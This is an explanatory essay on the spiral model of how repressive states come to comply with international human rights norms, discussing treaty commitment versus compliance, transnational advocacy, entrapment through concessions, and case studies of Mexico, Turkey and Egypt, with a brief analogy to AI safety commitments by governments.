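# The spiral model of how states come to comply with international norms

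## Human rights norms and foreign pressure on repressive governments

The spiral model is a theory in international relations about how pressure from home and abroad may lead a government that kills, tortures or arbitrarily imprisons its own people to obey international human rights norms. The political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published it in 1999 in *The Power of Human Rights*. In their account, a government moves through five phases, from repression and denial to routine obedience. The small concessions it makes along the way to quiet its critics are important because it may later find them hard to take back.

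The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Governments have signed statements about the safety of advanced AI systems, most of which were easy to sign and have no enforcement provisions. If governments that made similar promises on human rights were sometimes pressured into keeping them, the same might happen with AI. It would also be useful to know if governments have mostly broken their human rights promises without consequences.

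### Treaties that protect people from their own governments

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles cover rights ranging from the right to life to the right to rest and leisure. The delegates understood it as a statement of principles, and it was not legally binding. Binding treaties came later, including two general ones, usually called covenants, that entered into force in 1976 and divide most of the declaration's rights between them. Other treaties deal with a single wrong, such as torture, or a single group, such as children.

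Nearly every state has joined most of these treaties. The figures below, as of 30 April 2026, come from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The UN has 193 members, but some treaties also admit other states or bodies.

| Treaty | Year | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | 196 |
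| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 2006 | 193 |
| Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women | 1979 | 189 |
| International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination | 1966 | 182 |
| Convention against Torture | 1984 | 176 |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 1966 | 175 |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 1966 | 173 |

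These numbers are odd given who would have to enforce the promises. If a state breaks a trade agreement by raising a tariff, its trading partner loses money and can raise a tariff in return. Torture in a police station causes no loss to any foreign state, and no foreign state can sensibly retaliate by torturing its own citizens. The legal scholar Hathaway concluded in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that countries have little incentive to police one another in this area. Most human rights arrangements let one government formally challenge another, but the political scientist Moravcsik observed in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) that such challenges "almost never occur".

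Europe is the great exception because the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, lets individuals bring cases against their own governments before a court whose judgments are binding. As a result, governments have amended laws, reopened trials or paid damages in hundreds of cases. Moravcsik argues that new democracies wanted this system out of domestic self-interest, to constrain any less democratic government that might follow them. That does little to explain why a dictatorship would sign a treaty that has no court. Moravcsik doubts that such signatures matter much, and writes that governments seem to suffer no significant harm from the hypocrisy of signing unenforced declarations.

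Some repressive governments have changed. Guatemala's security forces killed more than 100,000 people between 1966 and 1986, but by 1997 forensic teams were digging up the mass graves and truth commissions were publishing reports on the killings. *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, Risse and Sikkink's opening chapter of the 1999 book, contrasts Guatemala with Tunisia and Kenya, where abuses had never been as severe but the situation stagnated or got worse over the same period. This contrast does not by itself show that foreign pressure or international norms explain the difference. The chapter itself holds that lasting improvement usually requires some political transformation at home, and a country that is changing its political system may stop torturing people for reasons unrelated to any treaty.

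### What a norm is

Risse and Sikkink adopt a standard definition of norms as "collective expectations about proper behavior for a given identity". The expectations must be shared, so an official's private belief that torture is wrong is an idea rather than a norm. They are also tied to identity, in that a community expects its members to behave in a certain way because of what they are (a doctor, say, or a civilised state) and judges those who don't.

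Norms also differ from rules that people follow for a reward. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the chapter cites, said that such rules take the form "Do X to get Y", while norms take the form "Good people do X". Suppose a lender offers a government a loan on condition that it closes a secret prison. A government that closes the prison for the money loses its reason to keep it closed once the last instalment arrives. A government that wants to be seen as decent by other governments, or to see itself that way, still has a reason to keep it closed after that.

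These motives are very hard to tell apart in practice. An army officer might stop ordering executions for several reasons. Somebody may have persuaded him that they were wrong, or he may fear a trial. His superiors may want foreign military aid restored, or the president may be tired of being snubbed at summits. The officer's behaviour looks the same in every case, at least until the pressure stops. According to the chapter, which lists possibilities of this kind, the research needed to decide between them often cannot be done.

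The book's argument also relies on the idea that liberal democracies recognise each other partly by their human rights records. A government that wants to belong to this group therefore has to care about its record, while one that does not should be much harder to influence in this way.

### Signing, ratifying and complying

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) is a good example of what states promise and how. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as extracting a confession, punishing or intimidating. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts the pain, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces in it, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. Under Article 2, war, political instability, any other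 emergency, or an order from a superior cannot justify torture. Each party must make torture a crime, investigate allegations promptly, keep statements obtained by torture out of court, and either extradite a suspected torturer found in its territory or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

A state usually joins such a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. When a treaty is subject to ratification, as the torture convention is, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the official keeper of several nuclear treaties. It also immediately obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which for a treaty among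 many states typically means depositing a document with a central keeper such as the United Nations, as Bradley (2011) explains in *Treaty Signature*. A state that did not sign can accede instead by depositing its own document. The torture convention needed twenty ratifications or accessions to enter into force, which it did on 26 June 1987.

Scholars of the spiral model distinguish commitment from compliance. Commitment means that a state accepts a norm as valid and binding on itself, usually by signing or ratifying a treaty. Compliance means sustained behaviour that conforms to the norm, so a single year without violations is not enough. A government that ratifies a convention against torture and bans torture in its penal code has committed itself, but it does not comply if its police keep beating suspects. The difference between commitment and compliance is called the compliance gap.

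Under the text of the United Nations Convention against Torture, a state faces few consequences if its conduct falls far short of its commitments. Each government reports on its own conduct to the Committee against Torture, ten experts elected by the parties, within a year of joining and every four years after that. The committee may comment on the report, and the government may reply. If reliable information suggests systematic torture, the committee can open a confidential inquiry, but its members may visit the country only with that country's agreement, and a state can opt out of the inquiry procedure when it signs or ratifies the convention. The committee can consider complaints from individuals only if the state has made a separate declaration allowing them, and complaints from other governments only if both states have made such a declaration. The convention prescribes no penalty for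 violations. A party can leave on one year's notice, although it remains answerable for what it did before its withdrawal took effect.

A government can therefore join, decline the optional procedures, and face little more than an exchange of documents every few years. Hathaway sees two opposite possible effects. Because ratifying requires almost nothing of a government, it may ratify to relieve pressure. Foreign critics may then reward its stated position while nobody checks how it treats prisoners, and it can avoid the more difficult reforms. But ratification also creates a public commitment that activists can cite years later when they press for improvements. She thinks both effects may be at work and may often cancel out. The spiral model emphasizes the second, which depends on someone citing the commitment.

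### Naming and shaming, and the boomerang pattern

Naming and shaming a government means publishing evidence of its abuses to an audience whose opinion it values or whose money it needs. This first requires evidence such as prisoners' names, dates of arrest, medical reports, and testimony from people who got out. A report has an effect only if it reaches readers who already think torture is wrong and who have some hold over the accused, such as a parliament that votes on foreign aid. Shaming also works on these readers. A government that likes to present itself as a defender of human rights finds it awkward to keep arming a torturer once its own newspapers have printed the details.

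The people who collect and pass on this information often belong to a transnational advocacy network, a group of activists, organisations and officials in several countries who share values and exchange information on an issue. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), published a year before the spiral model appeared, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how these networks operate and called the basic process the boomerang pattern. Activists blocked by their own government appeal to organisations abroad, which then get foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an E-International Relations article that aims to revise the theory, summarises the path as local, then international, then local again.

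Suppose that police in some country are holding forty strikers without charge. Their families petition the courts, which refuse to hear them, and the one newspaper that prints the story loses its licence. So the families send a list of names to a human rights organisation abroad. Its staff check the list, publish it and take it to legislators in a country that gives the government aid. The legislators hold a hearing, and their foreign minister brings up the forty names on his next visit. The government, which had ignored the families for months, then releases twelve of the strikers but keeps the other twenty-eight in prison. The spiral model deals with small concessions like this one.

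Risse and Sikkink assign these networks three tasks. The networks put the offending state on the international agenda and remind liberal states of the values they claim to hold. They lend legitimacy to the domestic opposition and give its members some physical protection, presumably because it is riskier to kill a prisoner whom foreign diplomats ask about by name. They also press the government both from abroad and from within the country, which leaves it fewer ways to continue its repression. Risse and Sikkink consider all three tasks necessary for lasting change, a strong claim that would be weakened if a country's rulers had permanently given up torture without such a network.

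*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" pattern in which international organisations, rather than local victims, start the campaign. Blocked from changing an international policy, they take the campaign to the local level and then back to the international level. This affects whom a campaign can claim to speak for, since campaigns that follow the original pattern get some of their authority from local people's requests for help.

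Governments have also learned to weaken the boomerang by obstructing the contact it requires between domestic groups and their allies abroad, including the flow of money. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 count of 130 countries that have restricted non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funds, and notes that many governments use digital surveillance to watch or suppress activists. However, activists can now gather and spread evidence more cheaply than in the 1990s, and Amnesty International has teams of students who help to verify video of abuses. Opponents of liberal norms can use the same methods. CitizenGo, a right-wing campaigning organisation that copied the techniques of progressive ones, has 18 million members and works in more than a dozen languages. Foreign campaigners once pressed governments mainly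 about their prisoners, but some may now also urge them to resist liberal norms.

### What the 1999 book set out to explain

The boomerang pattern describes a single round of foreign pressure on a government. It does not explain what happens after the twelve strikers walk out, or whether later rounds achieve more than the first. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink asked whether the principles of the Universal Declaration had affected how states treat their citizens, and why the effect was so much larger in some countries than in others. With colleagues, they compared eleven countries, in pairs from the same region.

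*The Power of Human Rights* could not track all thirty articles of the Universal Declaration in every country, so most of its chapters focus on what the editors call "rights of the person" and other scholars call physical integrity rights: freedom from killing, disappearance, torture and arbitrary detention by the state. The chapter on South Africa instead examines racial equality, and the one on Eastern Europe examines freedom of expression and assembly. The editors chose physical integrity rights partly because Amnesty International, United Nations bodies and national truth commissions had produced usable records of abuses going back to the mid-1970s. These rights also seemed the most likely place to find an effect, because more governments accept them as universal than accept most others in the declaration, and treaties cover them thoroughly. Risse and Sikkink argued that if norms had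 made no difference here, nobody should expect them to make a difference where there is less agreement.

Testing the model on widely accepted rights is a sensible way to look for failure, but success proves less. Evidence that a norm helps to stop torture, which hardly any government defends in public, may be a poor guide to norms whose content governments still dispute. The book covers well-known successes such as Chile and Poland, but it also includes places that looked unpromising, such as Guatemala and Indonesia, because an effect there would be harder to dismiss. Nearly all of these countries, though, were fairly weak states that had reason to care what richer ones thought of them. A second volume, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink 2013), added great powers, both democratic and authoritarian, as well as corporations and guerrilla groups.

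## Why a concession made to quiet critics might bind the government that makes it

When the government in the earlier example freed twelve of its forty strikers, it made a tactical concession, the spiral model's term for a limited step that a government takes to reduce pressure without believing in the norm. Signing a treaty can be another. The model's five phases begin with repression, followed by denial, in which the government rejects foreign criticism as interference in its internal affairs. Tactical concessions are the third phase. They are supposed to move a cynical government towards prescriptive status, the phase in which it accepts the norm as valid in its laws and public speech but may still break it. Scholars call this process entrapment because the government's earlier concession or words make later violations more damaging to it or harder to defend.

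The argument for entrapment has five steps:

1. A repressive government under pressure would rather give its critics something small than put up with the pressure or reform.
2. It expects the concession to cost it little.
3. The concession gives critics something they lacked, such as a freed leader, a legal organisation or a written promise.
4. Critics use what they have gained, so the next abuse costs the government more than the same abuse would have cost before.
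5. Withdrawing the concession would also be costly, so when the pressure rises again the easiest course is to concede a little more.

A government that makes several such concessions may end up accepting limits it would have refused at the start. This can happen even if nobody in the government is decent. But the government has to make a first concession that a well-informed and patient ruler would have avoided, and it is not obvious why it would do so.

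### Three routes from concession to constraint

One way a concession might bind the government is by strengthening its opponents. The freed strikers can hold meetings, raise money and tell reporters about the prison. Other people see that protest got somebody released, and some of them become less afraid to protest. Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that a treaty can have a similar effect, because it makes people aware of a right and gives them a moral and legal claim to it. If this is how entrapment works, historians should find new organisations after the concession, lawsuits and petitions that cite it, and former prisoners among the organisers. They also need to check whether the crowds were already growing before the concession, because in that case the protests may have caused it and might have continued without it. The usual example of this kind of mobilisation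 is the groups that formed in the Soviet bloc to monitor the Helsinki accords of 1975.

The government's own words can also trap it. Suppose that, on the day it frees the twelve, the government announces that it holds nobody without charge. The announcement is meant to end the criticism, but it gives up the argument that detention is a purely internal affair. Critics now only have to show that twenty-eight people are still in prison without charge, and the minister can lie about the facts, plead an emergency or release them. If a government is trapped this way, one would expect critics to quote its words back at it, and its spokesmen to stop denying that the norm applies and start disputing facts or claiming exceptions. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig has studied such traps in negotiations as part of what he calls rhetorical action. The most convincing evidence would be that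 audiences punish an abuse more severely when the government had promised to stop. That is hard to show, since it requires comparing similar abuses by governments that did and did not promise. The trap also depends on an audience that cares about the contradiction, so it will not work on a government that owns the newspapers and has indifferent allies.

Finally, officials may come to believe what they say. Someone who has told foreign delegations for ten years that torture is wrong may start to think so, and recruits who have never heard anything else may treat it as the normal standard of the job. In that case, good conduct should continue after the pressure stops, minutes of private meetings should match public speeches, and some officials should object to abuses even when this could hurt their careers. A change of staff can produce similar evidence. If a new president replaces the old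 police chiefs with reformers, the police force will appear to have accepted the norm even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

The three routes differ in how easily a government can reverse them. It can arrest the organisers again or wait for the audience to lose interest. Sincere belief is harder to undo, but also the hardest to document. A government that is really changing will probably show signs of all three at once.

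### Whether governments misjudge the cost

Risse and Sikkink argue that governments make the first concession mainly because they miscalculate its effects. In a passage that Simmons quotes, they write that states making minor concessions "almost uniformly underestimate the impact of these changes" and overestimate their support at home. This strong claim is easy to support by looking only at governments that later fell or reformed. But many governments may have made concessions that led to nothing, and those governments judged the impact correctly.

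Simmons's example of miscalculation is Chile, where General Augusto Pinochet's military government ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988. A decade later, British authorities detained Pinochet in London. His former human rights adviser said that "it never occurred to us" that anybody would use the convention in this way. (Simmons writes that Pinochet was extradited, but he never was.) Few people in 1988 could have predicted how much support there would be for universal jurisdiction, the doctrine that courts in any country may try certain crimes, including torture, wherever they took place. But this is an imperfect example of entrapment as the model describes it, because the consequences reached Pinochet personally, years after he had left the presidency, and cannot have made his government stop torturing people.

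If promises often trap governments, we would expect later governments to learn from earlier ones and refuse to make them. Simmons argues that limited information, political flux and short time horizons can lead a government to ratify a treaty without meaning to comply. These conditions could also explain why later governments still sign.

When information is scarce, a government struggles to foresee what will follow from a promise. Scarce information also makes signing more attractive, because the government can enjoy the credit for longer if outsiders cannot find out what happens in its prisons. Political conditions can also change after signing, so a reasonable forecast can prove badly wrong within a few years. Hardly anyone in 1979 expected the Cold War to end within a decade or so, yet its end greatly changed what citizens from Eastern Europe to Latin America could demand.

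Short time horizons are different because they do not involve any mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that praise for signing is worth 5 to a government now, and that signing will certainly cause it a loss of 20 in five years' time. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 means that the government counts a loss one year away at 90 per cent of its size, a loss two years away at 81 per cent, and so on. The future loss then counts as 20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8 today, which is more than 5, so the government refuses to sign. With a discount factor of 0.6, the same loss counts as only 20 × 0.6⁵ = 1.6, and the government signs. It will sign whenever its factor is below about 0.76. A factor of 0.6 can be reasonable for a general who thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each year in office and does not care what happens to his successors.

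Miscalculation can lead to the same decision. If the patient government wrongly believes that the chance of trouble is only 30 per cent, it expects a loss of 0.3 × 11.8 = 3.5 and also signs. An observer would find it hard to tell the two governments apart, but if both learned from the experience of others that trouble was certain, the patient one would refuse and the impatient one would still sign. So if entrapment relies on ignorance, every famous case should make the next one less likely, but if it relies on impatience, it can continue as long as there are insecure rulers.

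Simmons tested whether rulers ratify treaties for short-term gain by examining when governments ratified six major human rights treaties. Rulers who want praise now and are happy to leave the consequences to their successors should tend to ratify late in their time in office. She found little sign of this among governments in general. But in countries that had not been democratic at any time since the Second World War, rulers became more likely to ratify the longer they had been in power. This held for four of the six treaties, but not for the Convention against Torture, and the convention on racial discrimination showed the opposite pattern. Time in office is also a rough guide to how much time a ruler expects to have left, since a dictator in his fifteenth year may feel safer than one in his first.

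Simmons's evidence on scarce information comes from governments that ratify treaties after their neighbours do, which she calls "social camouflage". Critics have limited time and money, so a government that has not ratified a treaty attracts less attention as one of fifty holdouts than as one of five. Simmons found that neighbours' ratifications generally had more influence in regions with no human rights agreements of their own and, for most of the treaties, in places where governments controlled the press. If neighbours had persuaded governments to ratify, their influence should have been strongest in regions with many such agreements, where governments often discuss human rights, and where a free press lets people compare promises with practice. The pattern suggests that many governments signed when they thought nobody could easily check.

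The influence of neighbours was also stronger before 1990, and for most of the treaties it then turned negative. Simmons takes this to mean that insincere ratification became less useful as information improved. If she is right, governments learn, and fewer of them will be bound by commitments they made insincerely. It is also possible that most of the willing governments had ratified by then and the rest had strong reasons to hold out.

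Some governments see the danger in advance. In 1992 Michael Duffy, Australia's attorney general, explained why his country had taken so long to ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said Australian courts had sometimes read treaty terms more generously than the government thought appropriate, and that it was important that "governments assume burdens that are known". Australia has a common law system, in which judges tend to be independent and their rulings guide later courts. A treaty can therefore change domestic law in ways that last even if the government withdraws from it. Simmons found that common law countries were much slower to ratify five of the six treaties studied.

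Governments hesitate most to make promises where the courts are most likely to enforce them, which is some evidence that promises can bind. This caution also counts against the idea that governments almost always underestimate the consequences of their promises. A dictator with obedient judges has less reason to hesitate, and he may well be right to think he can safely sign.

### What governments receive for signing

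The argument also assumes that concessions bring some benefit. Many scholars have suggested that governments ratify human rights treaties hoping for aid, trade, investment or praise. Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, checked whether ratifying governments received any of these. They studied the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, and the optional procedures that let individuals complain under each. For aid and economic agreements, they compared the six years starting at ratification to similar periods in countries that had not ratified.

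They found no clear increase in aid. Their best estimate for the covenant was an extra $1.25 per person over six years, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 16 of 448 alternative versions of the aid analysis supported a reward. Norwegian officials told them that aid was on a "different track" from treaty ratification, and a German official also denied any link. A modest reward is still possible, because the upper end of the estimate for the covenant was $2.74 per person, and aid over six years averaged only $7.40 per person.

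Trade agreements were the one partial exception. Ratifying the covenant raised the chance of a trade agreement with another party to it by about 2.5 percentage points over six years, and accepting individual complaints under the torture convention had a similar effect. But trade itself did not detectably increase. Bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in another, did not become more likely after ratification, and they became less likely after states ratified the covenant or accepted its complaints procedure.

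Nielsen and Simmons also looked for praise, which would be much easier to give. In 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010, they found 16 that praised a country for joining or implementing a human rights treaty and 31 that criticised a country for breaking one, even though they were not specifically looking for criticism. They also read the 151 of 3,625 US State Department briefings that mentioned a country within the two weeks around its ratification. None praised the ratification, and the only one that alluded to it accused Cuba of trying to improve its image while cracking down on activists. Amnesty International published about as many critical reports on countries that had just ratified as on comparable countries that had not.

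These findings make it less likely that governments sign mainly to please foreigners. In the invented example, if praise is worth 1 instead of 5, even the impatient government refuses, because it still expects to lose 1.6. Nielsen and Simmons think domestic politics offers better explanations. For example, a ruler might sign to satisfy part of the opposition. But their results are about ratification, and they note that donors sometimes reward real changes in human rights policy, so freeing prisoners might bring rewards that signing alone does not. The 31 critical press releases give modest support to the idea that a government's words become a standard for judging it, although they do not show that any of the criticised governments changed its behaviour.

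### The objection that nobody enforces the promise

A sceptic can accept that critics will quote a broken promise and still deny that this does the government serious harm. Nielsen and Simmons cite the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who argued in 2000 that governments are generally unwilling to spend significant resources on influencing human rights abroad. If so, a government can sign the torture convention, continue to torture, and face little more than critical press releases.

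Signing a human rights treaty might even help a government by deflecting criticism, as Hathaway suggested. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui argued in 2005 that signing left governments free to "hide domestic human rights practices behind the veil of international law". James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011) suggested that a dictator may sign the torture convention and go on torturing to show his opponents that no promise will stop him. In that case, the concession would frighten his opponents, although the entrapment argument implies that it should encourage them.

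Nielsen and Simmons doubt that signatures hide much, because a government cannot gain much legitimacy from a treaty while others are examining its conduct. When the United States Congress banned economic aid to severe violators of human rights in 1975, it ordered reports on each possible recipient's conduct rather than relying on treaty ratification. Amnesty's criticism also did not drop, which counts against the idea that signatures hide abuses, at least from that organisation. Simmons adds that if governments risked nothing by making promises, all of them would have ratified immediately, whereas the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took ten years to collect the thirty-five ratifications it needed. This argument is weaker, since governments may also be slow because their parliaments are busy or nobody is pressing them.

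*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) makes a more general version of the objection. It responds to scholars who had observed that states usually obey treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to make, and may mostly choose undemanding ones.

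Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more punishment is needed to deter cheating. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to retaliate for two periods if the other cheats. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

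Downs and his co-authors wrote about treaties that limit things like tariffs, arms and pollution, but their definition is also useful for human rights. A ban on torture is shallow for a government that does not torture anyone and very deep for one that relies on torture to stay in power. If most countries that comply with the ban are of the first kind, we can learn little from their compliance about whether a promise could restrain the second kind. Simmons herself thinks that governments mostly ratify treaties they agree with and expect to follow. The entrapment argument concerns only the insincere minority, for whom the treaty is deep and foreign punishment is rare.

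Supporters of the spiral model can accept most of this and reply that the punishment may come from inside the country. Unlike foreign governments, a tortured suspect's family, lawyer and political party have a direct stake, and they may be able to strike, sue or vote. So whether a government can break an easily made promise with little consequence depends heavily on whether people at home find it worth their while to hold the government to it.

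### When people have reason to mobilise

Simmons argues that human rights treaties help most in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. Citizens' expected gain from mobilising shows why. It equals the value of the right to them, multiplied by their chance of winning it, minus the burden of trying. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that a government's promise raises the chance of success, for example because judges can now cite a treaty or officials are less willing to order a crackdown.

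| Regime | Value of the right | Cost of mobilising | Chance without promise | Chance with promise | Expected gain without promise | Expected gain with promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 100 | 20 | 2% | 4% | −18 | −16 |
| Transitional regime | 80 | 12 | 10% | 25% | −4 | +8 |
| Stable democracy | 10 | 2 | 60% | 70% | +4 | +5 |

People in the stable autocracy have the most to gain from the right, but they will probably fail and may go to prison. Although the promise doubles their chance of success, they are still better off staying at home. In the stable democracy, people already enjoy most of what the treaty protects. Campaigning for the rest is worthwhile with or without the promise, which adds little. The promise changes people's decision only in the transitional regime, where it turns an expected loss of 4 into an expected gain of 8.

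The result depends on the chosen numbers, especially the assumption that the promise raises the chance of success by fifteen percentage points in the transitional regime. If it raised the chance by only four points, to 14 per cent, the expected gain would be −0.8 and people would still stay at home. The calculation also treats citizens as a single group. Each person would benefit from a successful protest whether or not they took part, so many may leave the risk to others even when the group would gain. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right about some dictators, signing could also lower people's estimate of their chances of success.

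In the autocracy, mobilising would be worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 20 per cent, and the promise raises it only from 2 to 4 per cent. Something else, such as a split in the army or an economic collapse, would have to supply most of the remaining increase. A promise might therefore have no visible effect for years and then become useful once the regime had weakened, which would make it hard to tell how much the promise had contributed.

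## Later case studies of countries that stopped at promises

After 1999, researchers applied the spiral model to many more countries, including Mexico, Turkey, China, Israel and the United States. Anja Jetschke and Andrea Liese reviewed this work in *The Power of Human Rights a Decade After*, the second chapter of the 2013 volume. The studies covered more than twenty countries and largely confirmed the model's first three phases, from repression to tactical concessions. Many governments then reached prescriptive status, but far fewer went on to rule-consistent behaviour, the final phase, in which compliance is routine.

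The early phases are easier to confirm. Researchers can find tactical concessions almost anywhere, since most states have joined the torture convention and nearly every government eventually frees some prisoners. A foreign minister can sign a treaty in an afternoon, but ending torture requires thousands of police officers to question suspects differently, usually with nobody watching. Pressure strong enough to obtain the signature may therefore do little to change how police treat detainees.

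### Mexico and the foreign monitors

Mexico ratified both UN human rights covenants in 1981 but continued to treat outside scrutiny as interference. In the late 1980s, the opposition National Action Party complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about elections. The government replied that the commission would be intervening in the country's internal affairs.

The Mexican government found it harder to keep monitors out after 1994, when the Zapatistas, an indigenous rebel movement, rose up in the southern state of Chiapas. As Anaya Muñoz recounts in *The Role of International Regimes in the Constitution of State Behavior* (2011), Mexican activists worked with organisations in the United States and Europe to file petitions, request hearings and attend United Nations sessions. The government's main concession was to let monitors in. It invited the Inter-American Commission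 to make its first fact-finding visit in 1996, and in 1997 it agreed to invite the UN's special rapporteur on torture. That December, armed civilians linked to the ruling party killed forty-five people, mostly women and children, in the community of Acteal. International bodies then investigated Mexico more closely and published more about it. In 1998 the government accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which it had avoided for seventeen years.

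In 2000 the party that had complained about the elections won the presidency. Anaya Muñoz thinks the new leaders used international commitments to protect their human rights policies at home, much as Moravcsik says Europe's new democracies did. Some of Mexico's progress therefore came from a change of rulers rather than entrapment. Anaya Muñoz offers his account as an interpretation, not a test of causes. He had also represented Mexican organisations at a UN session in 1997.

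Progress stalled over security. In 2006 police committed abuses while putting down a protest movement in the state of Oaxaca, and at the end of the year the new president, Felipe Calderón, sent the army against drug traffickers. *Security and Human Rights in Mexico* (Anaya 2008), by the same scholar, examined whether foreigners were pressing the government over these two campaigns, which had attracted more international attention than any other security issue. It counted pressure as significant only if foreign governments or international bodies joined private organisations in openly criticising Mexico. By that standard, Mexico faced little significant pressure in Calderón's first eighteen months. In 1998 and 1999, by contrast, the European Union had named Mexico as a country of concern at the UN Commission on Human Rights.

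Anaya also examined whether the government was arguing in good faith, using signs that Risse had proposed. A government that is open to persuasion tells every audience the same thing and treats its critics as equals. It explains itself or even apologises when accused of a violation, and it sometimes changes its mind against its own interests. Anaya concluded that Mexico was instead engaged in rhetorical action, using the language of human rights strategically to win approval. According to the entrapment argument, such talk gradually narrows a government's choices. But Mexican officials had been talking this way for about a decade, and they may simply have become better at it with practice.

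By October 2026 Mexico had more than 135,000 missing people, according to El Imparcial's *Comité de la ONU lleva hoy ante la Asamblea General la crisis* (2026). That month the UN committee that monitors the treaty on enforced disappearances took the matter to the General Assembly under article 34 of the treaty, which covers disappearances that appear to be widespread or systematic. Cuarto Poder's *Desapariciones llegarán ante la Asamblea General* explains that the committee had never used this article before, and that the step was neither a resolution nor a judgment against Mexico. The committee's president said there were well-founded indications of crimes against humanity, while the government replied that it does not tolerate disappearances, as Vanguardia reported in *Defiende comité en ONU alerta sobre desapariciones* (2026). Officials also cited 2025 legal reforms that require authorities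 to investigate and start searching after every report. A week later the government announced that no country had proposed a resolution, according to El Imparcial's *México asegura que la Asamblea General de la ONU ya no tomará* (2026). It still disagreed with the committee but said it would keep supplying information.

Mexico's government now responds very differently than it did in the 1980s. It passes laws, hands over data and disputes the findings, as one would expect of a government in the prescriptive phase. The committee tried to hold the government to its promises, but apparently no foreign government was willing to take the matter further.

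### Justifications and excuses

Suppose the minister in the earlier example has to explain why twenty-eight strikers are still in prison. He might say that they were planning to blow up a railway bridge and that any responsible government would hold them. This is a justification, because he admits what the government did and says it was right. He might instead say that the provincial police locked them up without orders. This is an excuse, because he accepts that the detention was wrong but blames somebody else.

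If the minister excuses a violation by saying the police acted wrongly, he accepts the norm, and critics can ask when he will release the prisoners and punish the officers. They have much less leverage if he justifies the violation. Jetschke and Liese drew attention to counter-frames, which are rival justifications, such as national security, that make a violation acceptable to an audience. People who believe the story about the bridge will not be moved when critics quote the government's promises back at it, because they never thought those promises covered saboteurs.

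Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, accept that the original model needs correcting here. It assumed that governments concerned about their reputation would be vulnerable to shaming, but some have enough standing to contest the criticism. Human rights, they write, "are not the only discourse in town". One of their examples is the debate over "Asian values", in which several governments challenged Western-led human rights arguments.

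Armed groups make a counter-frame more persuasive because the government can point to real attacks. The people most likely to be tortured are suspected rebels, whom many voters fear, and few people will protest on their behalf. The government can also portray activists who take up their cases as rebel sympathizers, which may split the domestic opposition that the spiral model relies on.

A threat to the country's unity also matters abroad, because respect for borders is itself an international norm. Foreign governments that dislike torture may also dislike secession, especially if they face separatist movements of their own. The minister's argument would fail under the torture convention, but he only has to convince the people who could harm him, such as voters, generals and allies.

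### Turkey, Egypt and Indonesia

Turkey had strong reasons to improve its human rights record, since it wanted to join what became the European Union. In 1987 it let individuals bring complaints against it under the European Convention on Human Rights. Many Kurdish villagers and former detainees did so, and in 1996 the European Court of Human Rights made its first finding of torture, against Turkey. After the EU accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999, its parliament abolished the death penalty and rewrote the rules on police detention.

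Ümit Cizre's *The Truth and Fiction about (Turkey's) Human Rights Politics* (2001) and Liese's *Staaten am Pranger* (2006) study Turkey as a case of incomplete change. The main obstacle was the war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed movement that originally wanted a separate Kurdish state. Officials could present demands for Kurdish rights, and sometimes for fair trials, as threats to national unity.

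The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband, which should have weakened this counter-frame. But two months earlier, police had arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the president's main rival, in a corruption case, and they detained nearly 2,000 people during the protests that followed. The government may still have other reasons to imprison people when it can no longer cite an insurgency.

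Egypt joined the torture convention in 1986. Ten years later the Committee against Torture published the conclusion of a confidential inquiry, that the Egyptian security forces practised torture systematically. The government excused the abuses by blaming individual officers, and it justified its emergency powers, which lasted from 1981 to 2012, as necessary against armed Islamists. Liese's work on Egypt deals with a government that had accepted the ban on torture in law but saw little reason to enforce it. Its Western allies were poorly placed to press for enforcement because they were also worried about Islamist violence and needed its cooperation.

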